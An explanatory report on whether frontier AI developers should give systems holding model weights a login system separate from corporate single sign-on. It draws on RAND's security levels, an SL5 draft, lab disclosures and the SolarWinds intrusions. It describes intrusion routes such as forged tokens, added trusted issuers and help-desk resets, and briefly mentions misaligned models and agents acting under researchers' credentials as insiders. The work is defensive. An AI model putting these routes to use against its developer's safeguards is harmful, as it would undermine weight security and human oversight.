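# Separate identity systems for access to frontier model weights

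## What is an identity system, and what would separating it mean?

An identity system is the software, cryptographic keys and people through which an organisation decides who may sign in to its computers and what each person may do there. Many companies run one identity system for everything. An employee signs in once, and that login opens email, chat, the payroll site and the code repository. This is called single sign-on (SSO). Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, also hold the models' weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. Such a company can let the everyday login open the systems that hold the weights, or it can build a second identity system for those systems, with its own administrators, keys and recovery process.

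Theft of the weights matters because the weights are the result of nearly everything the developer spent on the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the weights pays none of that. The thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict what anyone does with the stolen copy.

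### One login, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to load an unreleased model and study its internal activity. Her login follows the general pattern in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Her login also has an extra step at the end to decrypt the weights.

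She starts by connecting her company laptop to a gateway, the server in front of the weight environment. That environment is the machines, storage and key services from which someone could read, use or copy the weights. The laptop matters even before anything has been checked, because every session she opens will run through it. Anyone who can install software on it, including the IT staff who manage the company's laptops remotely, can wait until she has signed in and then act as her without forging anything.

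The gateway redirects her to the identity provider (IdP), the service that checks who a user is and issues signed statements that other systems accept. The IdP looks up its policy for this gateway and asks her for proof, perhaps a password plus a tap on a hardware security key. (OpenAI uses such keys internally against phishing, according to IT Brief New Zealand.) Proving her identity this way is called authentication. The IdP checks her proof against the directory, the database of accounts, groups and permissions, which records which hardware key is hers. So a directory administrator can impersonate her by enrolling a different key on her account, and a caller can take over her account by persuading a help-desk worker who can reset logins.

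Once she has passed, the identity provider issues a token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require the token to name the issuer, the user and the intended recipient, and to include the time of issue, the period of validity, the time of the login and a unique identifier that prevents reuse. The identity provider digitally signs all of this with a private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key.

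Anyone who holds that private key can write a valid token for any user at any time. The password and the hardware key offer no protection, because only the identity provider checks them and the forger bypasses it. The private key is therefore a trust root, meaning a key or authority that other systems trust without further proof, so whoever controls it can impersonate anyone whose identity depends on it. In the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020, attackers took over administrator accounts, obtained signing certificates and created tokens that let them bypass multifactor authentication, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount.

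A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token, partly because it can work for much longer. The NIST draft recommends that a token last no more than an hour, but it lets an on-premises system use the same signing key for up to a year. A stolen key also lets an intruder forge tokens that are harder to trace. In the common "stateless" design, the gateway checks a token without contacting the identity provider, so a forged token leaves no trace in the identity provider's own login records. The draft requires all but low-impact systems to store the key in tamper-resistant hardware, which makes it much harder to copy. However, an intruder who controls the identity provider can still use the hardware to sign anything.

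After verifying the token's signature, recipient and dates to establish who the researcher is, the gateway must determine what she may do, which is called authorization. Many organisations record permissions as group membership in the directory, and the token carries that information to the gateway. Anyone who can edit the group can then grant access to the weights. A company can also keep the decision closer to the weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service, AccessManager, that routes requests to designated approvers. Access to storage containing model weights needs approval from several people and expires after a set period. The gateway's administrators have a less obvious way to grant access. They choose whose signatures the gateway accepts, so they can admit anyone by adding another issuer.

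The last step is decryption. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". A key service holds the decryption key and either releases it to approved users and programs or decrypts the weights for them. Its administrators can change who is approved. If the key service uses the same identity provider as the gateway to identify callers, a forged token works on both, so the key service is not an independent check. OpenAI has proposed encrypting weights so that only the processors of authorised parties can decrypt them. That would stop someone who had only copied the files from using them, but somebody would still have to maintain the list of authorised processors, and would sign in through an identity system to do it.

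The directory, the identity provider, the keys, the administrators and the recovery process together make up the identity plane. The researcher's login depended on perhaps half a dozen groups of people who could have given an outsider access. In a company with ordinary single sign-on, most of them work in corporate IT and have never needed access to a model.

### How two systems stay connected

In a federated login, the gateway accepts a login that another system's identity provider has verified. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* says that the receiving system, or relying party, opens a session based on an account at the identity provider and does not check the password or hardware key itself. This lets administrators set access policy in one place and close one account instead of many when an employee leaves.

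Synchronisation automatically copies accounts, and sometimes password data, from one directory to another, whereas federation only passes along a login. Suppose the weight environment has its own identity provider but fills its directory each night from the corporate one. A corporate administrator could create an account for a fictitious employee, and it would be copied into the weight environment that night. If password data is copied too, a password stolen from the corporate side also works in the weight environment.

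A second identity provider can also depend on the corporate one through federation. A company might install a new provider for the weight environment with its own signing key, then configure it to accept corporate tokens and issue its own in exchange, so that researchers don't need a second login. NIST calls such a go-between a federation proxy. The gateway checks only the proxy's signature, but the proxy relies on the corporate token when it signs, so a forged corporate token can be exchanged for a genuine proxy token. NIST grades the assurance of federated connections and requires a proxy to report the lowest grade along the path. The same reasoning applies to separation, so the new provider is only as independent as the weakest system it trusts.

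### A second account is not a second identity plane

The simplest apparent fix is to give the researcher two accounts, one for email and one for weights, with different passwords and perhaps different hardware keys. This helps somewhat, because a thief who tricks her into revealing her email password or hijacks her email session does not automatically get into the weight environment.

When a researcher's corporate and weights accounts share a directory and identity provider, an administrator who can reset one password can reset the other, and anyone who holds the signing key can forge a token for the weights account without its password. The test of any proposed separation is whether a corporate administrator, acting alone, could open a session in the weight environment as the researcher. Two accounts in one directory fail this test, so the boundary has to enclose the whole directory, including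 its keys and administrators. In Microsoft's Active Directory, the container intended for this purpose is the forest.

### Four degrees of separation

Real designs separate identity systems to different degrees, and four points on that scale describe most of the choices. In the table, a tenant is one customer's separate directory and settings inside a cloud identity service.

| What the two sides share | Full federation with corporate SSO | Federation plus a local check | Second identity provider that trusts nothing corporate | Second provider on an isolated network |
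|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Shared | Shared, with a local list of permitted people | Separate, with no automatic copying | Separate |
| Keys | Corporate signing key is enough to enter | Corporate key necessary; the local check has its own key | Separate; the gateway rejects corporate tokens | Separate |
| Administrators | Shared | Shared for the login, separate for the check | Separate | Separate |
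| Devices | Shared | Usually shared | Separate; corporate management of a laptop would restore the link | Separate terminals on the isolated network |
| Recovery | Shared help desk | Shared for the login, separate for the check | Separate | Separate |
| Hosting | Shared | Shared for the login; the check runs in the weight environment | Possibly the same cloud company, in another tenant | Own hardware on the isolated network |

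Under full federation, the weights are only as secure as the corporate identity system. A company can make that system very strong, but there is no second safeguard if it fails.

The local check is meant to catch a forged token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise against granting access on a valid token alone and recommend also considering context, such as whether the request comes from a registered device. How much this adds depends on where the check gets its facts. If the gateway requires "stronger authentication" but relies on the token to show that the user provided it, a forger can write that into the token. If it asks the corporate laptop-management tool whether the device is healthy, that tool's administrators can supply the answer. The check still works after the corporate plane is compromised only if it relies on something the weight environment enrolled itself, such as a hardware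 key that the researcher registered in person with the environment's own staff. The weight environment is then keeping its own records of people and keys, which makes it a small identity provider.

With a fully separate identity provider, a forged corporate token should not work, as long as the gateway rejects tokens signed with another system's keys. The NIST draft describes an attack in which this kind of check failed. Intruders used a stolen signing key that a cloud vendor had intended only for its commercial environments. Because of validation failures, the vendor's enterprise and government email systems accepted tokens signed with that key, and the intruders took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. The draft therefore says that a key generated for one segment must not work in any other.

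An isolated network removes the attacker's route to the gateway. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft aimed at the highest of RAND's five security levels, describes a network with no external connections and, within it, "weight enclaves" for the systems that handle weights directly. Every point of access is inside a physically hardened zone, so an attacker with a perfectly forged credential would still have to get into the building to use it. However, isolation alone does not guarantee a separate identity system. The draft's identification section covers how AI chips authenticate to one another, not how staff log in, and a company could build such a network and still bring in a new copy of the corporate directory on a disk every week.

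Experts disagree about whether isolation is practical. OpenAI argued in 2024 that "airgap" is an underspecified term, that managing computing infrastructure requires access to it, and that nearly all the benefit of weights comes from using them online. It preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems run without internet access where the work allows. Thiergart and colleagues consider a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, where a model's value comes more from internal work than from serving the public. Both positions can be right for different copies of the weights, because a copy that answers millions of outside requests is much harder to isolate than one that only researchers use.

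Outsiders can rarely tell which degree of separation a company has reached. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research infrastructure used Microsoft's cloud identity service, Entra ID, as its identity foundation, but did not say whether researchers reach the weights through the same tenant that handles their office accounts. AccessManager's approvals could count as a local check, unless the approvers sign in through that tenant. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes one team responsible for building identity systems for model weights, customer data and other critical systems. One team can build two separate planes, but if its members administer both, the administrators row of the table reads "shared". The most recent account, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reports that the company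 removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, but does not mention the login system.

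## What do weight-security standards and AI labs ask for?

Two public documents, RAND's 2024 report and the draft SL5 Standard, set out in detail how a company should protect model weights. Neither calls for a second identity provider, and RAND's list of measures begins with single sign-on. But some of RAND's stricter measures are hard to meet if the weights and email share a login system.

### RAND's levels start from single sign-on

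RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted its recommendations into five security levels. RAND defines each level by the attacks a system should be able to stop, from amateur attempts at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. It then lists measures that would probably stop those attacks. The lists are a rough benchmark, so a company can meet a level by other means.

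RAND lists single sign-on at SL1 because each separate way of logging in gives attackers another target. In that entry, RAND does not discuss how much more an attacker gains by breaking the one login that remains. RAND also advises companies at SL1 and SL2 to use a standard identity provider without modifying it, because a home-made one is more likely to add vulnerabilities than to remove them. From SL3 upwards, it considers more custom work worthwhile, as long as the company builds on established products.

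RAND probably doesn't mean to require single sign-on for access to the weights at SL5, even though each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The single sign-on entry at SL1 is about "corporate systems", and at SL5 the weights mostly sit on an isolated network that a corporate login page could not reach.

SL2 adds hardware security keys. Anyone who interacts with the weights, or with the code and settings that protect them, must use the key every time, or at least whenever more than about 60 seconds have passed since the last check. This would hamper the IT employee who controls a researcher's laptop and waits for her to sign in, because he could act as her for only about a minute after each tap. It does much less against a forger with the identity provider's signing key, who can skip any check that the identity provider makes.

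Another SL2 measure could stop the forger. RAND wants the keys that decrypt the weights to depend on authentication, for example by generating them from a password or a hardware device. If the system can't compute the decryption key without the researcher's device, the forger gets only an encrypted file, but if a key service gives the key to anyone with a valid token, the forger gets the weights. RAND also requires a key management system at SL2, and a company could satisfy the wording with either design.

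### The access caps leave out the administrators

SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, and a large part of it consists of reducing how many people can get at the weights. RAND sets a maximum for three kinds of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
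- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

Nobody keeps access permanently, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce the trade-off between security and research access, because a researcher who can run experiments without being able to read the weights poses less risk.

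Caps on authorised users help because each authorised account is another one that a thief could take over. But these caps usually don't include the administrators of the login system. If 20 people may copy the weights, and 15 corporate administrators can each reset any of those 20 people's logins, then 35 people can obtain a copy, including 15 administrators who have no reason to.

RAND's wording elsewhere does cover those administrators, because it counts access to any code or configuration that affects the security of the system as a sensitive interaction. The settings of an identity provider that admits people to the weights surely qualify. At SL3, security staff must review a sensitive action before it takes effect, which RAND accepts may cause a significant delay, and at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. A corporate IT team edits groups, enrols new keys and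 connects new applications all day, and few companies would tolerate a security review of each change. A company that took the rule seriously would therefore have a strong reason to give the weights their own identity provider, where changes are rare enough to review. RAND does not draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from the definition.

The SL3 rule on dedicated devices also supports a separate identity system, though less clearly. Machines that hold weights, or information critical to their security such as encryption keys, must not also run less secure applications. A corporate identity provider's signing key seems to be critical information if it can grant access to the weights, and the provider is mostly used to sign people in to email and chat. Whether that counts as a less secure use of the machine is a matter of interpretation.

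Some of RAND's limits on copying also depend on correctly identifying users. In one SL3 option, researchers can run any code in a secure environment, but each has an output quota of perhaps 1 gigabyte a month, and no more than about 50 accounts get one. RAND notes that some frontier models already take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more. A thief with one stolen account would need 1,000 months to extract a one-terabyte model. An intruder who controls the identity provider could impersonate all 50 researchers and extract it in 20 months. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the stored file, partly because compressed copies still work reasonably well. The intruder would then need at most two months.

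A limit on total output does not have this weakness. RAND's example is 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, and the ceiling stays the same however many accounts an intruder controls, provided that he cannot log in and raise it. (Fifty full quotas would exceed that ceiling sixty times over for a one-terabyte model, so a company could not use both of RAND's example figures at once.)

### When do two defences count as one?

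SL3 also requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. RAND defines these as layers "each believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". The reasoning is that capable attackers sometimes know of software flaws or methods that nobody else does, so any single layer may fail without warning. Reviewers test each layer separately, and if one fails, the company must treat the whole system's security as having failed.

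Whether a shared identity provider violates this definition depends on what the company counts as a layer. If a gateway and a key service both accept corporate tokens, they form a single layer, because one forged token gives access to both. An approval system is part of the same layer if its approvers sign in with corporate tokens.

Suppose instead that the second layer is a network cable too slow to carry the weights out in a useful time. An attacker who steals the signing key is still limited by the cable's speed. The two layers are therefore independent, and the company meets the SL3 rule even though it has one shared identity provider.

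RAND's definition allows a shared identity provider, but everything that relies on it counts as one layer, however many products that includes. A company then needs only one additional layer that does not rely on the corporate login at SL3, but three at SL4 and seven at SL5.

RAND leaves the choice of layers to the company's security team, but its SL4 measures include some good candidates. One is a hardware limit on the total data leaving the protected machines, set at perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. Another is guards on every route to those machines. A third is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor holds the decryption key and runs only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's responses. Each of these could still depend on the corporate directory in a way nobody has noticed. For example, the directory might control the door badges,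 or the engineers who sign the audited code might log in through it. A company that shares its directory would have to look for such links in every layer it counts.

Under RAND's rules for security testing at SL3, an elite outside team receives employee credentials, the system's design and its code, with instructions to pay special attention to authentication at the interface to the weights. The team can generally have any further access that helps it test a different part of the system. A company could therefore give the team control of the corporate identity provider and see which defences still hold.

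The numbers four and eight are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed. Their opinions converged on SL1 and SL2 but varied more at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Corporate login matters much less at SL5 because, apart from copies in production use, weights stay on a completely isolated network, where people work with them locally and in person, never alone. RAND also forbids any way of recovering a lost key, so an attacker can't gain access by calling a recovery desk and deceiving its staff. In 2024, RAND wrote that no company could yet achieve this level.

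### The SL5 Standard does not cover staff login

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Their draft contains 43 controls, written as additions to a NIST catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations already use. None of them requires a separate identity provider for staff.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip features. A company can set up an identity provider much faster, so the draft's omission of a separate one does not mean it approves of shared logins. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. They plan to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline, and to map the two to each other in later revisions.

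Several of the 43 controls do affect who can sign in. Because the network is isolated, a login page inside it cannot send a researcher to the corporate identity provider, so the company has to run an identity service inside the network. Any accounts it imported from the corporate directory would first have to be screened in a separate staging area, like all external data. But the screening is designed to find attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and jailbreak attempts, so a list of accounts that includes a fictitious employee could well pass.

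The draft prohibits interactive coding inside the weight enclaves. A researcher who wants to study a model's internal activity has to submit code for others to test and sign before she can get the results. This sharply reduces what she could steal in a session, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever can sign code. The login that protects the signing process therefore matters at least as much as the researcher's own.

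The draft also calls for dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve certain actions, particularly those involving protected models or the keys to them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a "custodian", someone vetted at the highest of five levels. A company can enforce dual authorization by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person holds all of it, or by using software that records two approvals. The software option is only as secure as the login system that identifies the approvers.

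Thiergart and colleagues require every link between facilities to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The same argument could apply to login systems, but the draft makes it only for the encryption devices.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

According to OpenAI's 2024 account of its research infrastructure, employees request access through an approval service called AccessManager. When someone searches for a resource, GPT-4 suggests a narrow role that would grant access to it, because people otherwise tend to ask for broad ones. A human checks the request. Several people must approve it only if the policy for that role requires it, as OpenAI says it does for storage that contains weights. Anyone who can edit those policies could therefore remove the requirement, and the account does not say who can edit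 them or how those people log in.

According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI uses Microsoft's Entra ID for both logins and anomaly detection. An intruder who took over Entra ID might control both the logins and some of the alerts. Under RAND's definition, the login and anomaly detection systems would count as one layer, although OpenAI may well have other monitoring that does not depend on Entra ID.

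OpenAI's proposals for the wider industry do not mention a separate identity system either, at least as The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* summarises them. The six measures range from trusted computing on AI chips to audit programmes. "Network and tenant isolation" comes closest, but a company could isolate its machines from one another and still use one directory to control who can log in to all of them.

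OpenAI says in a document about its partnerships with national governments that it protects its models with a zero-trust architecture. In such a design, the system checks each request, and being on the company network does not by itself give a user access. RAND asks for progressively stricter versions of the same approach from SL1 to SL4. Zero trust makes it harder for an intruder to move from one machine to the next. It also makes the identity provider more important, because many more access decisions depend on it.

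Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic reasonably claims that this makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights, but the claim does not cover a compromise of the identity system that authenticates every account.

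Anthropic also lists "single sign-on integration" among its access controls. It does not say whether that login covers the weight systems, whether the second person approves requests through it, or who administers it. It also does not give the number of people who may request access, so an outsider cannot compare that number with RAND's caps. It acknowledges that its controls have exceptions and bypasses, which it is working to reduce.

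Anthropic set out to stop roughly the same attackers as RAND lists for SL3: criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some insiders. It excludes state attackers who target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. It commits to robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no such access.

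This definition classifies employees by their official access. An identity administrator with no permission to touch weights would count as a basic insider, and therefore as someone Anthropic has promised to guard against. If the weight systems rely on the company's ordinary single sign-on, that administrator may be able to sign in as a researcher, and perhaps as the approver too. Keeping the promise would then require either a separate identity provider or some check that the administrator cannot influence. Anthropic may have one of these, but its description does not make clear whether it does.

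OpenAI's 2026 measures mainly limit what AI systems can reach. After a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. SecurityWeek reports that model-written and other untrusted code must now run inside stronger sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can access.

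These measures still have some bearing on identity, because an AI agent working inside a research environment also needs credentials and may borrow those of the researcher who started it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider, but leave measures specific to it for later versions of their draft. RAND tells companies to track which services and processes have access to what, but its SL3 caps limit only the number of people with access. A company could therefore authorise only 20 people and still have hundreds of agents acting under their names.

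## Is it better to harden one login system or to run a second?

A company can protect its weights from a stolen login by making its corporate identity system harder to break into, or by building a second system so that a breach of the first does less damage. The choice depends on how much an intruder gains by controlling the corporate system and on how well the company would run two systems.

### What control of the corporate login gives an intruder

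An intruder who controls the corporate identity provider can get past a gateway that accepts corporate logins in several ways, which differ in how visible they are and how long they last. A forged token stops working once the company replaces the signing key and the gateway rejects the old one. Resetting a researcher's password or enrolling a new hardware key on her account leaves a record, but a busy help desk creates similar records every day.

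An attacker can also add his own account to the group that may use the weights, without touching the account of anyone already in it. Some directories assign people to groups automatically based on details such as their department, so he may only need to change the details on his own account. Microsoft's *Protect M365 From On Premises Attacks* (2026) advises companies to treat the owners of groups that control access as privileged users, because anyone who takes over an owner's account can decide who gets access.

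The longest-lasting method is to add a trusted issuer. The intruder configures the corporate provider to accept logins from an identity provider that he runs. The corporate provider then issues the gateway a genuine token for anyone his provider names. The gateway's list of accepted issuers hasn't changed, so its administrators have nothing to notice. Replacing the corporate signing key does not shut him out.

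In all four cases the gateway works exactly as its designers intended. It has no flaw for the weight environment's staff to patch.

### The SolarWinds intrusions of 2020

The SolarWinds intruders forged tokens and, in some places, added trusted issuers. They were active from at least March 2020, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an advisory from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

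The best-known way in was Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds. The intruders inserted malicious code into Orion, and the code was signed with SolarWinds's own certificate. Customers commonly give Orion very broad privileges so that it can monitor their whole network, which made it useful to the intruders. But CISA found that they had also entered some victims' networks by guessing passwords or using poorly protected administrator credentials, so avoiding Orion was not enough to be safe.

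The intruders used their control of the victim's Active Directory to forge what CISA calls "unauthorized but valid tokens", mainly to read email and other data in the cloud. According to Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromises* (2020), such tokens work on any vendor's system that trusts the stolen certificate.

According to Microsoft (2020), the intruders' alternative to stealing the certificate was to add or change a federation trust. CISA believes an intruder did this in one of the incidents it handled, and warns that logins may then happen outside the organisation's own infrastructure, where its staff may not see them.

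The intruders also added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read data. At an AI company, training and evaluation jobs also run under application accounts, some of which must be able to read weights. An intruder who forged an administrator's token once could add a credential to such an account and keep using it after the company changed its signing key.

The intruders were hard to remove. Replacing the signing certificate once did not lock them out, because the software keeps accepting the old certificate for a while to give other systems time to switch to the new one. Microsoft's surest remedy was to cut the trust between a company's own servers and its cloud accounts while repairing the servers. CISA told organisations with forged tokens to treat their entire identity trust store as compromised, and said that in many cases a full rebuild was safest.

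CISA had also seen the intruders target the email accounts of IT and incident-response staff. Many of Microsoft's customers therefore built a second identity system during the crisis because they could no longer trust the first. It was a new cloud tenant, completely isolated from the corporate one, for the few people running the response.

This case is strong evidence that a breach of corporate SSO also compromises the systems that federate with it. It is much weaker evidence about how much a second identity system would have helped. Neither CISA nor Microsoft describes a victim that had put its most valuable systems behind a separate login, so nobody can tell from these accounts whether the intruders would have reached those systems anyway.

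### The case for hardening one system

Some of the US government's conclusions from these intrusions favoured hardening. *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA), says the techniques do not in themselves reveal a flaw in the design of federation. Federation is as secure as the servers that check users and sign tokens. The NSA therefore advised organisations to lock down their SSO settings, harden those servers and monitor how tokens are used.

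About a year later, OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), a memorandum from the White House budget office, told civilian agencies to consolidate on "as few agency-managed identity authentication systems as practicable". One reason is that a large agency with many logins can't promptly disable the accounts of everyone who leaves. Two login systems would create the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a researcher who resigns could lose her corporate account the same day but keep her weights account until somebody remembers to disable it.

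The strategy also argues that one system gives security staff a better view of what each user does. That would have helped against forged tokens. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* recommends searching for logins at a service that have no matching event at the identity provider. Defenders need both sets of records to do this, and each extra identity provider gives them more to match. They also need old records, and CISA notes that standard Microsoft licences kept only 90 days of audit logs.

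Consolidation also makes strong protections easier to apply everywhere. OMB requires agency staff to use phishing-resistant logins and rules out text-message codes and phone approval prompts, because a convincing fake login page can capture either. It also wants account recovery to be slow and difficult for an attacker, with checks in person or by live video. A company with one identity team has to get these protections right only once, and splitting that team may leave it with two mediocre systems.

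Another argument for hardening the corporate login is that attackers may also want an AI company's training methods, source code and staff email. These may all remain behind that login, and a second identity system for weights would not protect them.

It is less clear how well hardening can work against a capable state. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Practitioner guidance for securing Microsoft Active Directory services in your organization* (2023) recommends demanding measures, including hardware tokens for every account, administrative computers with no internet access and administrator rights that expire after each task. But the guidance says it is not meant to stop more sophisticated threats, such as attacks through unknown software flaws or expert insiders.

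It also points out that domain administrators can grant themselves further privileges at any time, and that Active Directory has few technical means of preventing this. Hardening can reduce the number of these administrators and make their accounts harder to steal, but each remaining one can still access everything that depends on the directory. In a company of several thousand people, somebody has to hold that power to keep email and payroll working.

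### The case for a second system

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recommends separate accounts for IT administrators, with their own passwords and keys, in its *Recommendations to secure administration of IT systems* (2018). It also recommends a dedicated directory for these accounts, which must not be exposed to less trusted environments such as the office network, because whoever controls the directory has every privilege over the systems it governs. A thief has at least as much reason to want the accounts of researchers who can copy weights as those of IT administrators.

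A second system can have far fewer administrators, since it might serve one or two hundred people. It is also simpler. The corporate provider has to work with email, travel booking, timesheets, HR records and sales software, and some of those products need permission to change accounts. The weights provider needs to work with a gateway, a key service and perhaps a few research tools. Its settings rarely change, so a new trusted issuer or an extra administrator would stand out. In a large corporate directory, the same change might look like routine work.

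The main benefit of a second login system is that a corporate breach no longer opens the gateway automatically. Intruders have to find a way across, such as a help desk or management tool that serves both systems. They may well find one, but searching takes time and risks detection.

Microsoft's advice combines the two approaches. It urges companies to put as many applications as possible on Entra ID, the cloud login service it sells. But it also advises keeping cloud administrators' accounts fully separate from the company's own servers, because an intruder on those servers would reach the cloud mainly through federation and account synchronisation. Microsoft's *Use cloud-only privileged accounts* rates this change as medium effort for the IT team and low impact for users.

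However, this advice is about separating a company's own servers from the cloud. Many companies now run their everyday login in the cloud as well. If such a company follows the advice, its administrators and sales staff still have accounts in the same tenant, so it has not gained a second identity system.

A company that runs two login systems can keep some of the advantages of one. Both systems can send copies of their logs to one monitoring team. When people leave, the corporate system could close their accounts in the weight environment through a connection that cannot create, reopen or change accounts. An intruder could use that connection to lock researchers out, which would be a nuisance, but not to get in.

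### A worked example

Suppose that each year an intruder has a 5 percent chance of taking over the corporate identity system and a 2 percent chance of breaking into the second system directly. If he takes over the corporate system, he has a 20 percent chance of getting from it into the second. Suppose also that anyone who controls the logins the gateway requires can get the weights. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published reliable ones for AI companies, but they show which quantities matter.

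Under federation, the company loses the weights with a probability of 5 percent.

If the gateway relies on the second system alone, the intruder can break in directly (2 percent) or cross over from the corporate system (20 percent of 5 percent, which is 1 percent). The chance that neither happens is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.970, so the chance of a loss is about 3.0 percent.

If the gateway requires both logins, an attacker has to compromise both the corporate system and the second one. The chance that the corporate system falls is 0.05. If it does, the second system holds only if the direct attack and the crossing from the corporate system both fail, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. That leaves a 0.216 chance that the second system also falls, so the chance of a loss is 0.05 × 0.216, or about 1.1 percent.

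The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a second system run so badly that it has an 8 percent chance of being compromised directly.

| What the gateway requires | Yearly chance of loss, second system well run (2%) | Yearly chance of loss, second system badly run (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate login (federation) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Second login alone | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Both logins | 1.1% | 1.3% |

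A company that relies on a badly run second system is worse off than if it had never built one. The break-even point is a direct risk of about 4 percent, lower than the corporate system's 5 percent, because the second system also carries the 1 percent risk of a crossing. A second system that is only as good as the first therefore makes things slightly worse, so it has to be better to be worth having on its own.

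With a direct risk of 2 percent, the second system stops being an improvement once the chance of an attacker crossing between systems exceeds about 61 percent. A chance that high is plausible for a company whose two systems share a help desk, administrators and laptops.

Under the same assumptions, federation becomes the safer choice if spending the second system's budget on hardening the corporate system would cut that system's risk from 5 percent to below about 3 percent. Hardening also better protects everything else behind the corporate login. A company that still accepts text-message codes can probably achieve such a cut more easily than one that already follows all the standard advice, because it has many more cheap improvements left.

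The worst arrangement is to accept either login. A company might do this during a migration, when only some researchers have moved to the new system. The intruder then needs to compromise only one of the two systems, and the chance of a loss rises to 6.9 percent.

### How independent are the two systems?

The example optimistically assumes that, apart from the 20 percent chance of crossing, a corporate breach doesn't make a breach of the second system more likely that year. If both systems run the same software, one unknown flaw could open both. The NSA reported in December 2020 that attackers were using such a flaw in VMware's identity products to forge logins. Both systems are also more likely to be breached in a year when a capable state takes an interest in the company.

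Engineers who build redundant systems have studied this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probabilistic methods from reliability and safety engineering also apply to security, including to the question of how independent the layers of a defence are. Bessani, Obelheiro and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Diversity on Intrusion Tolerance*, note that the security gains of a system built to survive the loss of some components depend directly on the assumption that the components fail independently.

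Failures with a shared cause can greatly increase how reliable each component needs to be. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* discusses a calculation for a system with three components. If they failed independently, the system would meet its target even if each had a failure probability of 1.8 percent. Once the calculation allows for causes that affect several components together, each component's failure probability has to be below 0.5 percent.

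The same is true in the worked example. If the two identity systems were fully independent, requiring both would bring the risk down to 5 percent of 2 percent, or 0.1 percent. The 20 percent chance of crossing between them makes the risk about eleven times as high. With both logins required, the company would therefore reduce the risk much more by closing routes between the systems than by strengthening either one.

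The example also assumes that a breach can spread only from the corporate system to the second one. If an intruder who started in the second system had a 20 percent chance of reaching the corporate one, the risk when both logins are required would rise from 1.1 to about 1.5 percent.

Finally, the probabilities stay fixed whichever design the company picks, but attackers will adapt to the design. An intruder who learns that the corporate login no longer opens the gateway will put more effort into the login that does. The 2 percent should therefore describe a system that a determined thief has made his main target. A company that estimates it from the years before the move, when the system drew fewer attacks, will set it too low.

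### Requiring both systems to agree

When both logins are required, a researcher signs in through the corporate identity provider and the second one, and the gateway lets her in only if it receives a valid token from each. An intruder still needs the corporate login, so the risk can't exceed that of the corporate login alone, and even the badly run second system helps. The design also largely solves the offboarding problem, since closing a leaver's corporate account shuts her out of the weights at once.

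The gateway has to check that both tokens belong to the same person, using a list that the weight environment keeps itself. Otherwise an intruder could combine a forged corporate token for one researcher with a second login stolen from another.

The rule requiring both systems must also apply to the gateway's administrators. If they can sign in with the second system alone, an intruder who controls that system can log in as one of them and switch off the corporate check. The risk then goes back to 3.0 percent, even though company policy still requires both.

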